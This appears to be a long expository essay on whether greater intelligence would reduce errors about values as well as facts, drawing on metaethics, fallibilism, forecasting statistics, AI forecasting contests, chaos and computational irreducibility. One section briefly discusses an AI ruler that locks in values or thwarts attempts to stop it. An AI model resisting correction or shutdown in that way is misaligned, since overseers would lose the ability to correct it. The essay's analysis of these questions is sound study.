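# Whether greater intelligence reduces error about values as well as facts

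## Errors about facts, errors about values, and what intelligence could change

People make mistakes about how the world works and, it seems, about what is worth wanting. A doctor who bled patients to cure fever had a false belief about what bleeding does. A slaveholder who knew exactly what slavery did to people and still thought it acceptable made some other kind of mistake. Philosophers disagree about what kind, and some deny that it was a mistake at all.

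The disagreement bears on what to expect from superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Such a system would presumably commit fewer factual errors, meaning false beliefs about what is the case or what would follow from an action. It is harder to say whether it would also commit fewer value errors, meaning mistakes about what is good, right or worth pursuing, by whatever standard makes such judgements correct. This definition leaves the standard open because rival accounts of it differ greatly on how much intelligence would help to avoid such mistakes.

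### An example: ending ageing

Suppose a superintelligent AI governs a civilization and can release a treatment that stops people from ageing. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) lists the elimination of ageing among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. If the population stays the same size, the treatment reduces births, because births per year equal the number of people divided by the average lifespan. Eight billion people who live 80 years on average have 100 million births a year. If the average rises to 1,000 years (accidents would still kill people), there is room for 8 million.

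Over ten thousand years, the first world contains about a trillion lives and the second about 80 billion. Both contain 80 trillion years of life, so the ruler cannot decide by adding up years. It has to answer several kinds of questions.

| Question | Kind | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the treatment work in everyone, and does it keep working? | Factual | Biology |
| How many people can the civilization support at once? | Factual | Resources and technology |
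| Would the same people hold the same offices for centuries? | Factual | Politics under conditions nobody has seen |
| Is one life of 1,000 years better than twelve or so of 80? | Evaluative | Whether continuing a life matters more than starting one |
| Does a person who never comes to exist lose anything? | Evaluative | Who has a claim on the ruler's concern |
| Would very long lives stay worth living? | Mixed | How people would feel, and what makes a life worth living |
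| Would limits on births be oppressive? | Mixed | How officials would enforce them, and which freedoms count most |

One way to tell errors about facts from errors about values is to ask whether two people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree. If they could, some of their disagreement is about values.

The questions that mix facts and values are easy to misclassify. "Would society stagnate?" sounds purely factual, but two people with the same forecast may disagree about which changes count as progress. It is just as common to mistake a factual disagreement for a moral one. Someone may oppose the treatment on what sound like moral grounds only because they expect people to get bored after three centuries. If that expectation is wrong, and they drop the objection on learning so, the objection rested on a factual error. Many apparent disagreements about values may be of this kind,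 and anything that corrects factual errors would resolve them, leaving the harder disagreements that persist when everyone has the facts right.

### What "more intelligent" can mean

The word covers at least four different advantages.

- More information. The ruler has evidence that people lack, such as the medical history of everyone who has taken the treatment.
- More computation. It draws more conclusions from the same evidence. It can work through what a thousand-year career does to pensions, inheritance and promotion, where a human committee would stop after the first step or two.
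- Wider search over options. It considers plans that nobody had on the table: treatment in exchange for a promise to have no children, say, or a lottery for births, or new settlements that make room for more people.
- Fewer biases. It is free of some of the systematic distortions in human judgement, for instance an attachment to the eighty-year life simply because everyone grew up with it.

A system can have any one of these without the others. It might reason at length from poor data, or have excellent data and consider only two plans. Wider search by itself lengthens the list of things the ruler could do without correcting any of its beliefs. The ruler still ranks that list using the beliefs and values it already has.

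The last advantage is also less straightforward than it looks. Bostrom expected that artificial minds might guard easily against some human biases while running a greater risk of mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make." Calling something a bias also requires a standard that it departs from. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but people disagree about what the standard for values should be. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold observe that people find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers, and they hope, as most readers will, that AI will do better. But someone who thinks that people owe more to their own than to strangers would call part of that indifference a value and would object to a machine that had removed it.

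### What it would be to get values wrong

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Four metaethical positions each give a different account of errors about values.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On their view, the ruler can be wrong about the worth of a new life much as an astronomer can be wrong about the mass of a star, and so can all of humanity. Intelligence could then help a good deal. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes moral reflection on this view as truth-seeking, in which the thinker tests moral hypotheses against evidence about harm, rights and other relevant considerations, and drops those that fail. More information and computation should improve these tests. But the existence of moral facts does not guarantee that this or any other procedure would find them,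 so a realist needs a further premise to conclude that a better reasoner would.

A second group ties correctness to idealized values, meaning what a person or group would want after full information and careful reflection. A value error is then a gap between what people want now and what they would want under those conditions. Estimating that gap is largely a matter of predicting facts about people, so it seems like something a superintelligence could do well. Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, distinguishes two versions. In one, there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into a consistent set of preferences, even though there are no facts about what everyone should value. In the other, there are no such facts, but each person's reflection eventually settles on some values, which that person can reasonably call their real values.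 Both versions assume that reflection settles, but Wei Dai also lists the possibility that it does not.

Simple subjectivists drop the idealization and hold that what is good is relative to what someone actually favours now, which leaves little room for value error. People can still choose bad means or misjudge their own attitudes, as when they say they want to live forever and then decline the treatment. Intelligence would help with both, but it could not show anyone that their basic preferences were mistaken, because on this view nothing could. The ruler's risk of error then depends on whose attitudes count. If its own do, it can hardly go wrong about the ends it favours. If the attitudes of the people it governs do, it needs a very good survey of them and a rule for combining the answers, which simple subjectivism does not supply.

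Error theorists think that all claims of this kind are false. They argue that moral claims presuppose objective moral properties, and that no such properties exist. "Fewer, longer lives would be better" and "more, shorter lives would be better" are therefore both false. A superintelligence could eliminate its moral errors by giving up its moral beliefs, but it would still have to decide what to do about the treatment. Lu suggests that moral reflection could continue under error theory as an inquiry into what moral practices do, for example whether they promote cooperation or keep a society stable. A more intelligent system would be better at that inquiry, but it would still need some reason to want cooperation and stability, and an error theorist cannot offer a moral one.

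Other positions include non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements are neither true nor false. Lu notes that non-cognitivists can still find a kind of logic in moral attitudes, so presumably violating that logic would be a kind of mistake. The four positions above are enough to show how much the title question depends on metaethics, since only the realist view allows that everyone could reflect perfectly, agree, and still be wrong.

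### The optimistic claim

Bostrom argued that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. Where ethical questions have correct answers that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately than people can, just as it could in physics. He extended the claim to policy and long-term planning, which depend heavily on knowing which measures would lead to which results.

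He also described a way to use the advantage without settling what ethics is. People who are unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have evaluated it if they had more memory and intelligence and had thought about it very long and carefully. In the ageing case, the ruler would predict what its subjects would conclude about the unborn if they had several lifetimes to think about it, and would not need opinions of its own. The proposal is strong because it turns at least part of an evaluative question into a factual one, and even many doubters grant that a superintelligence would be good at answering factual questions.

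In the comments on *Pausing AI is the best answer to post alignment problems*, an essay on LessWrong, one reader argued that if moral realism is true, and "moral error" means something separate from choosing bad means to given ends, then there must be a way to infer which values are correct. The reader concluded that a superintelligence will succeed in doing so, since "making correct inferences is a superintelligence's whole schtick." Wei Dai replied that moral errors are a concern for non-realists too, and suggested that there may be right and wrong ways of forming preferences.

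The argument's conclusion is much stronger than Bostrom's claim. His phrase "more accurately" compares the system with human beings, while "will not make such errors" covers all possible moral mistakes. To get from one to the other, the reader has to assume that the right values can be inferred from something the system already has, and that it makes every such inference correctly.

A definition of superintelligence can also include part of the conclusion. Bostrom counts "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence vastly outperforms the best human brains. If wisdom includes good judgement about what matters, any system that meets this definition has better values than we do, or at least a better grasp of them, and the open question is whether anyone can build one.

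Grasping the right values is also different from acting on them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

### The fallibilist denial

Fallibilism is the view that any belief might be wrong, however well supported it looks. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, named the view and, according to Leite's *Fallibilism*, gave it its most influential formulation. A fallibilist about superintelligence holds that however intelligent the ruler became, its verdict on the treatment could still be mistaken. This applies to both the forecast and the evaluation.

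People can be wrong for two different reasons. The first, which the philosopher John Norton calls human frailty in *Epistemic Fallibilism*, is that they misremember, miscalculate and see what they expect to see. Greater intelligence might greatly reduce these errors. The second, which he discusses in *Inductive Fallibilism*, is that evidence about the cases someone has examined never guarantees anything about the rest. This limit comes from the logical relation between evidence and conclusion, so it applies to every reasoner, however able.

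Peirce relied heavily on the second reason. He argues, in passages collected in Floridi's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, that whenever we reason about the world we judge a whole collection from a sample, so our reasoning can never give us absolute certainty, exactness or universality. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* he borrows a joke that the sun, which stood still at Joshua's command, might have wiggled a very little when Joshua was not looking. Particles might likewise depart from the laws of mechanics by less than anyone can perceive, and nobody has the right to rule this out. The ruler is in the same position, because a century of flawless trials does not entail that the treatment is safe in year 900.

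It is less clear that this argument applies to values, since nobody concludes that "a new life matters as much as a longer one" by sampling. Peirce did extend his fallibilism beyond conclusions drawn from samples to mathematics, as The Dish's *To Doubt With Conviction, Ctd* (2010) mentions. But philosophers usually call a justification fallible if someone could have it and the belief still be false. Many realists think that basic moral truths are necessary and so cannot be false, which means that no justification for believing them would count as fallible on this definition. Leite discusses an alternative, on which a belief is fallible if it could have failed to be knowledge for one reason or another, but does not find it fully satisfying. A fallibilist about values therefore cannot just borrow the argument about samples, and may have to rely more on the reasoner's own tendency to make mistakes,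 which is the source of error that intelligence might reduce.

None of this is scepticism, the view that nobody knows anything or has good reason to believe it. According to Floridi, a sceptic would have to accept that knowledge is unattainable, that truth is unreachable, and that no belief about the world can be justified. Peirce rejected all three claims. He thought that inquiry gets closer to the truth over time, even though no one can certify that it has reached it. He also objected to doubting everything as an exercise, and wrote that inquiry needs "a real and living doubt" to begin. Most epistemologists today are fallibilists and tend not to be sceptics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*.

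Leite explains how a person can treat a question as settled for inquiry and action while staying open to new evidence. You know who the president is, even though your evidence does not rule out that the president died in the last five minutes. In the same way, a fallibilist ruler could release the treatment and even say it knows the treatment is safe. It would also keep watching for signs of trouble and give a fair hearing to anyone who thought the whole policy was wrong.

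Fallibilism is therefore compatible with Bostrom's claim. A ruler could be far better than any human at answering moral questions and still could be wrong about any of them. Fallibilists reject only the inference that a ruler who makes fewer errors makes none. The possibility of error does not determine how many errors the ruler would still make, or what kind.

### Why it matters for government by AI

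The answer matters for proposals to let an aligned superintelligence govern, where "aligned" means that it reliably pursues the values people meant it to have. *Pausing AI is the best answer to post alignment problems* presents a dilemma for such proposals. If the builders lock in the system's values, they must solve the relevant moral philosophy beforehand, because nobody can revise those values later. If they leave the system corrigible, meaning that people can change it, whoever gets control of it first can use it to take over. A commenter suggests a middle course, in which the system accepts new values only through a legitimate process that requires many parties to sign off. If greater intelligence reliably removed value errors, and the system acted on what it learned, locking in would be much less frightening, because the builders could tell the system to find out what is good and leave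 the rest to it. If greater intelligence does not remove those errors, a ruler that wrongly decided against new births might keep to that decision for as long as it held power. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might be able to thwart any attempt to stop it, and he warned of a "false utopia" that looks desirable from our present viewpoint but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Price and Vold raise a concern that applies even if the ruler judges well. They think that safety may require giving such machines moral authority, but they doubt that people are ready for "ethical overlords", however good, who decide for them how long they live or how many children they have.

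## How intelligence removes factual error, and what it leaves

Even if a superintelligence could be wrong about any fact, it might be wrong so rarely that nobody would need to worry. How much error would remain depends on its sources, which statisticians divide up in a standard way.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the ruler in the ageing example has to forecast how many people will ask for the treatment in its first year. Its forecast would come out a little differently if it had sampled other records or followed another line of reasoning. The true number also depends on things its evidence does not reveal, such as a health scare next spring. If error means the squared difference between forecast and outcome, its expected value has three parts:

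expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the gap between the ruler's average forecast and the best forecast that its evidence supports. Variance measures how widely its forecasts scatter around their own average. The noise term measures how widely outcomes scatter around the best forecast. This last term is the irreducible error, the part that no better reasoning from the available information can remove. (The formula assumes that the accidents in the ruler's reasoning are unrelated to the accidents in the outcome.)

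More computation most directly reduces variance. A reasoner with more time can attempt the same problem repeatedly and average the answers. If the errors are independent, doubling the number of attempts halves the variance of the average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, but the bias did not change, because averaging does not remove an error that all the answers share.

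Computation can also remove bias that comes from taking shortcuts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) argues that human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so there is less reason for it to take the shortcut.

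More information reduces the noise term, because how much error is irreducible depends on the information the forecaster has. Searching through more options affects none of the three terms, although the same ability might reduce bias by finding an explanation the forecaster had overlooked.

The methods of successful forecasting bots are consistent with this. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which covers the forecasting platform's tournaments for AI systems, reports that winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the rest. Most winners also averaged several forecasts, which reduces variance, and then adjusted the result for miscalibration, which is a form of bias.

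Building a larger model may reduce bias and variance at different rates. Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The team also reported that on the hardest questions in a general knowledge exam, variance made up a constant or growing share of the error as models grew. That result is less certain, because *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that the bias term in the team's main measure is zero whenever a model's most common answer is correct. All of the error on that question then counts as variance, even if the model rarely gives any other answer.

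### A worked example with probabilities

Forecasters often state the probability that an event will happen. The usual measure of their error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose the best available information supports a chance q that the voters of some province will accept limits on births, and the ruler forecasts p. Its score will be (1 − p)² if they accept and p² if they refuse, so the expected score is

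q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecaster. If q is 0.7, an uninformed forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, and the best possible forecast, 0.7, has an expected score of 0.21. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 16% of the expected error and leaves 84%.

An inconsistent forecaster can do worse than one that always says 0.5. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, always saying 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Saying 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half gives 0.26, of which 0.01 comes from bias, 0.04 from variance and 0.21 from noise. Averaging enough of these forecasts would bring them to a steady 0.6 and reduce the error to 0.22, but no amount of averaging would remove the 0.01 that comes from bias.

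New evidence can lower the floor itself. Suppose a survey shows that provinces like this one come in two equally common types, with a 90% chance of acceptance in one and 50% in the other. The best forecasts for the two types then have expected scores of 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17 instead of 0.21. How far unlimited evidence could lower the floor depends on the process that produces the outcome, and the floor may stay high if that process is chaotic.

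### Why bias needs feedback

A reasoner can measure its own variance by answering the same question many times and comparing the answers, but this doesn't reveal its bias, since a hundred answers that agree may all be off by the same amount. To find its bias, it needs to compare its answers with something outside its own judgement, which for forecasts is usually the outcome.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such feedback. They trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events that had already happened. The model read only material from before a cutoff date, gave a probability, and received a reward based on how close that probability was to the outcome. The questions concerned events 7 to 90 days ahead. The team compared five reward formulas, all of which favour honest probabilities,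 and tested the resulting models on 965 new questions.

The Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165 with the formula that lowered it most. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.110 to as low as 0.043. The model improved much less at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Given one of each, the untrained model gave the higher probability to the event that happened about 72% of the time, and the best trained model did so about 75% of the time. Feedback seems to have corrected the model's confidence more than it improved its ability to predict which events would happen.

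The scores also need a baseline for comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) explains that a forecaster who ignores the questions and always states the overall frequency of "yes" can score well when outcomes are lopsided. In the test by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so giving 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. The trained model's error was about a fifth lower.

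Feedback also moves a reasoner only towards what the feedback rewards. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They expect the first gap, along with variance, to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, and worry that the second would then dominate where people have specified the objective badly. The second gap is small for forecasts, because an event such as an election shows whether the forecast was right. No event will show whether creating a new life matters as much as extending an existing one, so a ruler biased on that question would have no comparable score to learn from.

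### How AI forecasters compare with people

The most informative forecasting contests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some researchers have tested models on past events and reported that the models beat the best human forecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* treats such claims with suspicion because information about the outcome can leak into what the models read.

Metaculus avoids this problem by having bots and professional forecasters answer the same live questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the professionals'. Zero means a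 tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals did. By summer 2026 this figure had risen to more than 99%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for that season, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

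The tournaments also show the effects of computation and averaging. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. Averaging more bots did not always help. In the summer, the team of ten came close to a tie, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots shared mistakes that did not cancel out.

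ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the best of them from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions built from data series such as share prices, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. When the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* came out, the statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two, which turned out to be much closer.

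In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone. Teams do better, and the AI systems have had two years to improve since then. The institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

ForecastBench also shows forecasters a market price for about half its questions, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 entries did better than copying that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none demonstrably did better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between AI and human forecasters on these questions may therefore partly reflect the accuracy of the market price, which both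 could use.

Neither human nor AI forecasters are close to certainty. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives the October scores on an index where always forecasting 50% earns 50 and omniscience earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

### Looking further ahead

These contests concern the near future. Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months, and a typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Forecasts of more distant events tend to be less accurate, because today's evidence is a weaker guide to them and the noise term grows. Dominus found a difference even over ten days. Across 3,175 questions, market prices had an average Brier score of 0.0767 on the day forecasts were due and 0.0843 ten days earlier, which is about 10% worse.

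There is much less evidence about longer horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall, so general forecasting skill was no more or less useful than specialist knowledge over periods of up to three years.

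Most forecasts over longer horizons have not been scored. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It estimated 7%. A second system estimated 8.8% for a similar question, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may share a bias, and nobody can check until 2040. A ruler forecasting whether the same people would hold the same offices for centuries would have to wait far longer for feedback. In the meantime it would have to rely on shorter-term forecasts and on historical cases that might not resemble its own.

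### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conjectured that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that such events have a high irreducible error and that human performance is "essentially near that limit", so greater intelligence would do little to improve forecasts. They acknowledged that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

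The prediction has held so far. The Metaculus professionals can see one another's forecasts and discuss them, which makes them the kind of team that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and no bot team has beaten them. But many of the questions are about business or technology, so this is only a rough test of geopolitical forecasting. AI systems have also reportedly made large profits on prediction markets. Alexander met a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months, and believed him. Profits that large are some evidence of skill, though speed and luck can also produce them, and founders whose systems lose money have less reason to talk about it.

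The reason behind the prediction is harder to test, because an improving system will eventually match people whether or not it is about to stop improving. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between the last two Metaculus seasons is too small to show whether progress has stalled, and the scores cannot rise far above zero if the professionals really are near the limit.

The best argument for a nearby ceiling on forecasting accuracy comes from a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. The study found that the typical error of prediction markets was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models on sports, and 6% smaller on film revenues. Perhaps the simple models were already almost as accurate as any forecast could be. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues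 use salary caps and player drafts to keep games close. In the sports data, the markets beat constant 50% forecasts by about 0.04 on the Brier score. On Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical by his account, the professionals beat such forecasts by 0.13. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated the objection and looked separately at games between strong and weak teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. But those games come from the same leagues, so they are weak evidence about wars or elections.

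Alexander gives 70% odds that AI will go far beyond the best people, but the gains he has in mind are modest. He imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. Using rough analogies with chess and past advances in forecasting, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it a 54% to 62% chance on average. So even on his view, most of the uncertainty would remain.

Some results would be more informative than parity. If bots beat professional teams season after season on live geopolitical questions, the conjecture would be false. A subtler test is to combine an AI forecast with a human one. If the combination is more accurate than the human forecast alone, the human forecast still had removable error, whether the AI added new information or only cancelled some noise. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) ran this test against prediction markets. Its system was less accurate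 than the market, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so at least in that test the market was not at the limit.

De Neufville gives another reason to expect progress. Today's bots still have obvious, fixable faults, such as failing to read web pages that people can read. If they match professionals despite these faults, they should do better than professionals once the faults are fixed, unless the faults barely affect their performance.

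Evidence for a ceiling near human level would be that well-calibrated systems built on different models and sources stopped getting better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, even with more computation and research. The systems would also converge on the same probabilities, and combining their forecasts with people's would never beat the best system alone. That would still not prove that people were at the limit, because some kind of evidence nobody had thought to collect might make even lower error possible.

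### Mathematics, where reasoners can check their answers

Mathematics largely avoids the two main obstacles to better forecasts. There is no noise, because a statement either follows from the axioms or does not, and a reasoner can check a proof without waiting for events. Mathematics is a verifiable domain, a field in which people can check answers by proof, experiment or outcome.

Checking answers is much more powerful than averaging them. Suppose a system finds a correct proof on only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. If it makes 500 attempts and a reliable checker rejects the bad ones, the chance that at least one correct proof remains is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A forecaster with 500 different forecasts can average them, but cannot pick out the right one until the event has happened.

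AI progressed quickly in mathematics during 2026. In June, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right on a test written by leading mathematicians. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, who had been working with the company's model Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis. On the same day, other mathematicians announced their own proof of that version, made without AI.

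Such results make it plausible that a superintelligence would make very few lasting errors in mathematics. How much that would help it rule depends on how much of the work of ruling it could turn into mathematics. It could prove that a pension scheme for people who live a thousand years stays solvent if they retire at certain ages and die at certain rates. It would still have to forecast whether they will retire at those ages, and the proof would not make that forecast more accurate.

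## Why some social outcomes resist prediction

If people lived for a thousand years, forecasting when they would retire would be harder than proving a theorem about their pensions, and some of the forecast's error might be impossible to eliminate. Small uncertainties can grow into large ones, and the only way to learn the outcome of some processes may be to follow them step by step. People also change what they do when they hear a forecast. Any of these could leave a superintelligent ruler unable to foresee parts of its own society's future.

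### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ₀ and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is about δ₀e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

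If errors double every two days, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by about 20 days, because errors take about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that these logarithmic returns limit even a mind with unlimited computing power, because no measurement is perfectly precise.

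*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the example of an object whose position each second, in metres, is its previous position squared, minus 1.9. A forecaster who knows the starting position to within the width of an atom can predict the object's movements for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds. Measuring down to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, extends it to about 154 seconds.

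The forecaster in this example already knows the exact equation, so the example does not establish the paper's conclusion that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. People forecasting elections have no such equation and therefore have much more to gain from better models.

Some features of a chaotic system are easy to predict. Even a crude measurement can establish that the object in the example always stays between −2 and 2 metres. *Prediction* (2010) mentions the roughly 10²⁵ molecules of air in an office. Nobody could predict the path of any one molecule beyond a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is easy to forecast. Similarly, a ruler might be unable to predict who will hold office in three hundred years but still be able to forecast how long a typical official will stay.

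Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even such averages are hard to predict. In one, the averages drift unpredictably. In the other, the system can settle into any of several patterns depending on how it starts. Suppose a society without ageing could end up with either regular turnover in its offices or permanent rule by its oldest members, depending on small early events. The average length of a career would then be as hard to predict as who will hold a particular office.

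### Whether weather forecasts have a two-week limit

According to the horizon formula, forecasters can see as far ahead as they like if they measure precisely enough. This may not hold for real weather, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in weather systems 1,000 kilometres across take eight days to ruin a forecast. Errors in systems half that size take four days to spread to the larger ones, errors in systems half that size again take two days, and so on. The forecast would then fail within 16 days however precise the measurements, because the total of 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … never exceeds 16.

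Meteorologists have long put the limit for a single detailed forecast at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges this limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make retrospective forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring each forecast closer to the weather that had actually followed. These adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases tuned over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

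They needed to know the outcome to find these starting conditions, so the method cannot yet improve a real forecast. Some of the adjustments seem to have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When the team gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

Such models may also be unable to show how far ahead the weather can be predicted. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they did poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. One of their own models could run backwards and recover the weather up to 6.5 days earlier. In the real atmosphere, growing errors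 should make this practically impossible. GraphCast may therefore be more predictable than the atmosphere itself.

To test their explanation, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks of the same design on different parts of the data from a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the explosive growth of errors, while those trained on only the slow variables, at wider intervals, did not and forecast those variables about seven times more accurately. The team found a similar trade-off among the official versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the hourly version. Some of that difference may arise because the hourly version reuses its own output 24 times as often.

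The two-week limit therefore still holds for forecasts made in advance, though it is now less certain how far the limit could move with better methods. The experiments also show that ignoring details can sometimes improve predictions of large-scale events.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the fastest way to find their exact outcome is to run them step by step. Unlike chaos, this would hinder even a forecaster who knew the starting state perfectly. In *Intrinsic limits in science*, Wolfram suspects that the limits people attribute to chaos only reflect an incomplete analysis of the systems.

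Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, uses bacteria to explain what a shortcut is. Suppose a population starts with one bacterium, and every bacterium divides in two each generation. Finding the population after 20 generations by adding each new bacterium separately takes more than a million additions. Doubling the total each generation takes 20 steps, and calculating 2²⁰ by repeated squaring takes about five. An irreducible process has no shortcut of this kind.

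Wolfram's best-known example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black or if at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from one black cell, it produces this:

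```
step 0    ....#....
step 1    ...###...
step 2    ..##..#..
step 3    .##.####.
step 4    ##..#...#
```

The Rule 30 pattern has some regularity on the left, but the column below the first black cell looks random. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that this column does not start repeating in the first billion steps. Finding its nth cell by running the rule takes on the order of n² cell updates. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether any method could find the cell with less than about n units of work.

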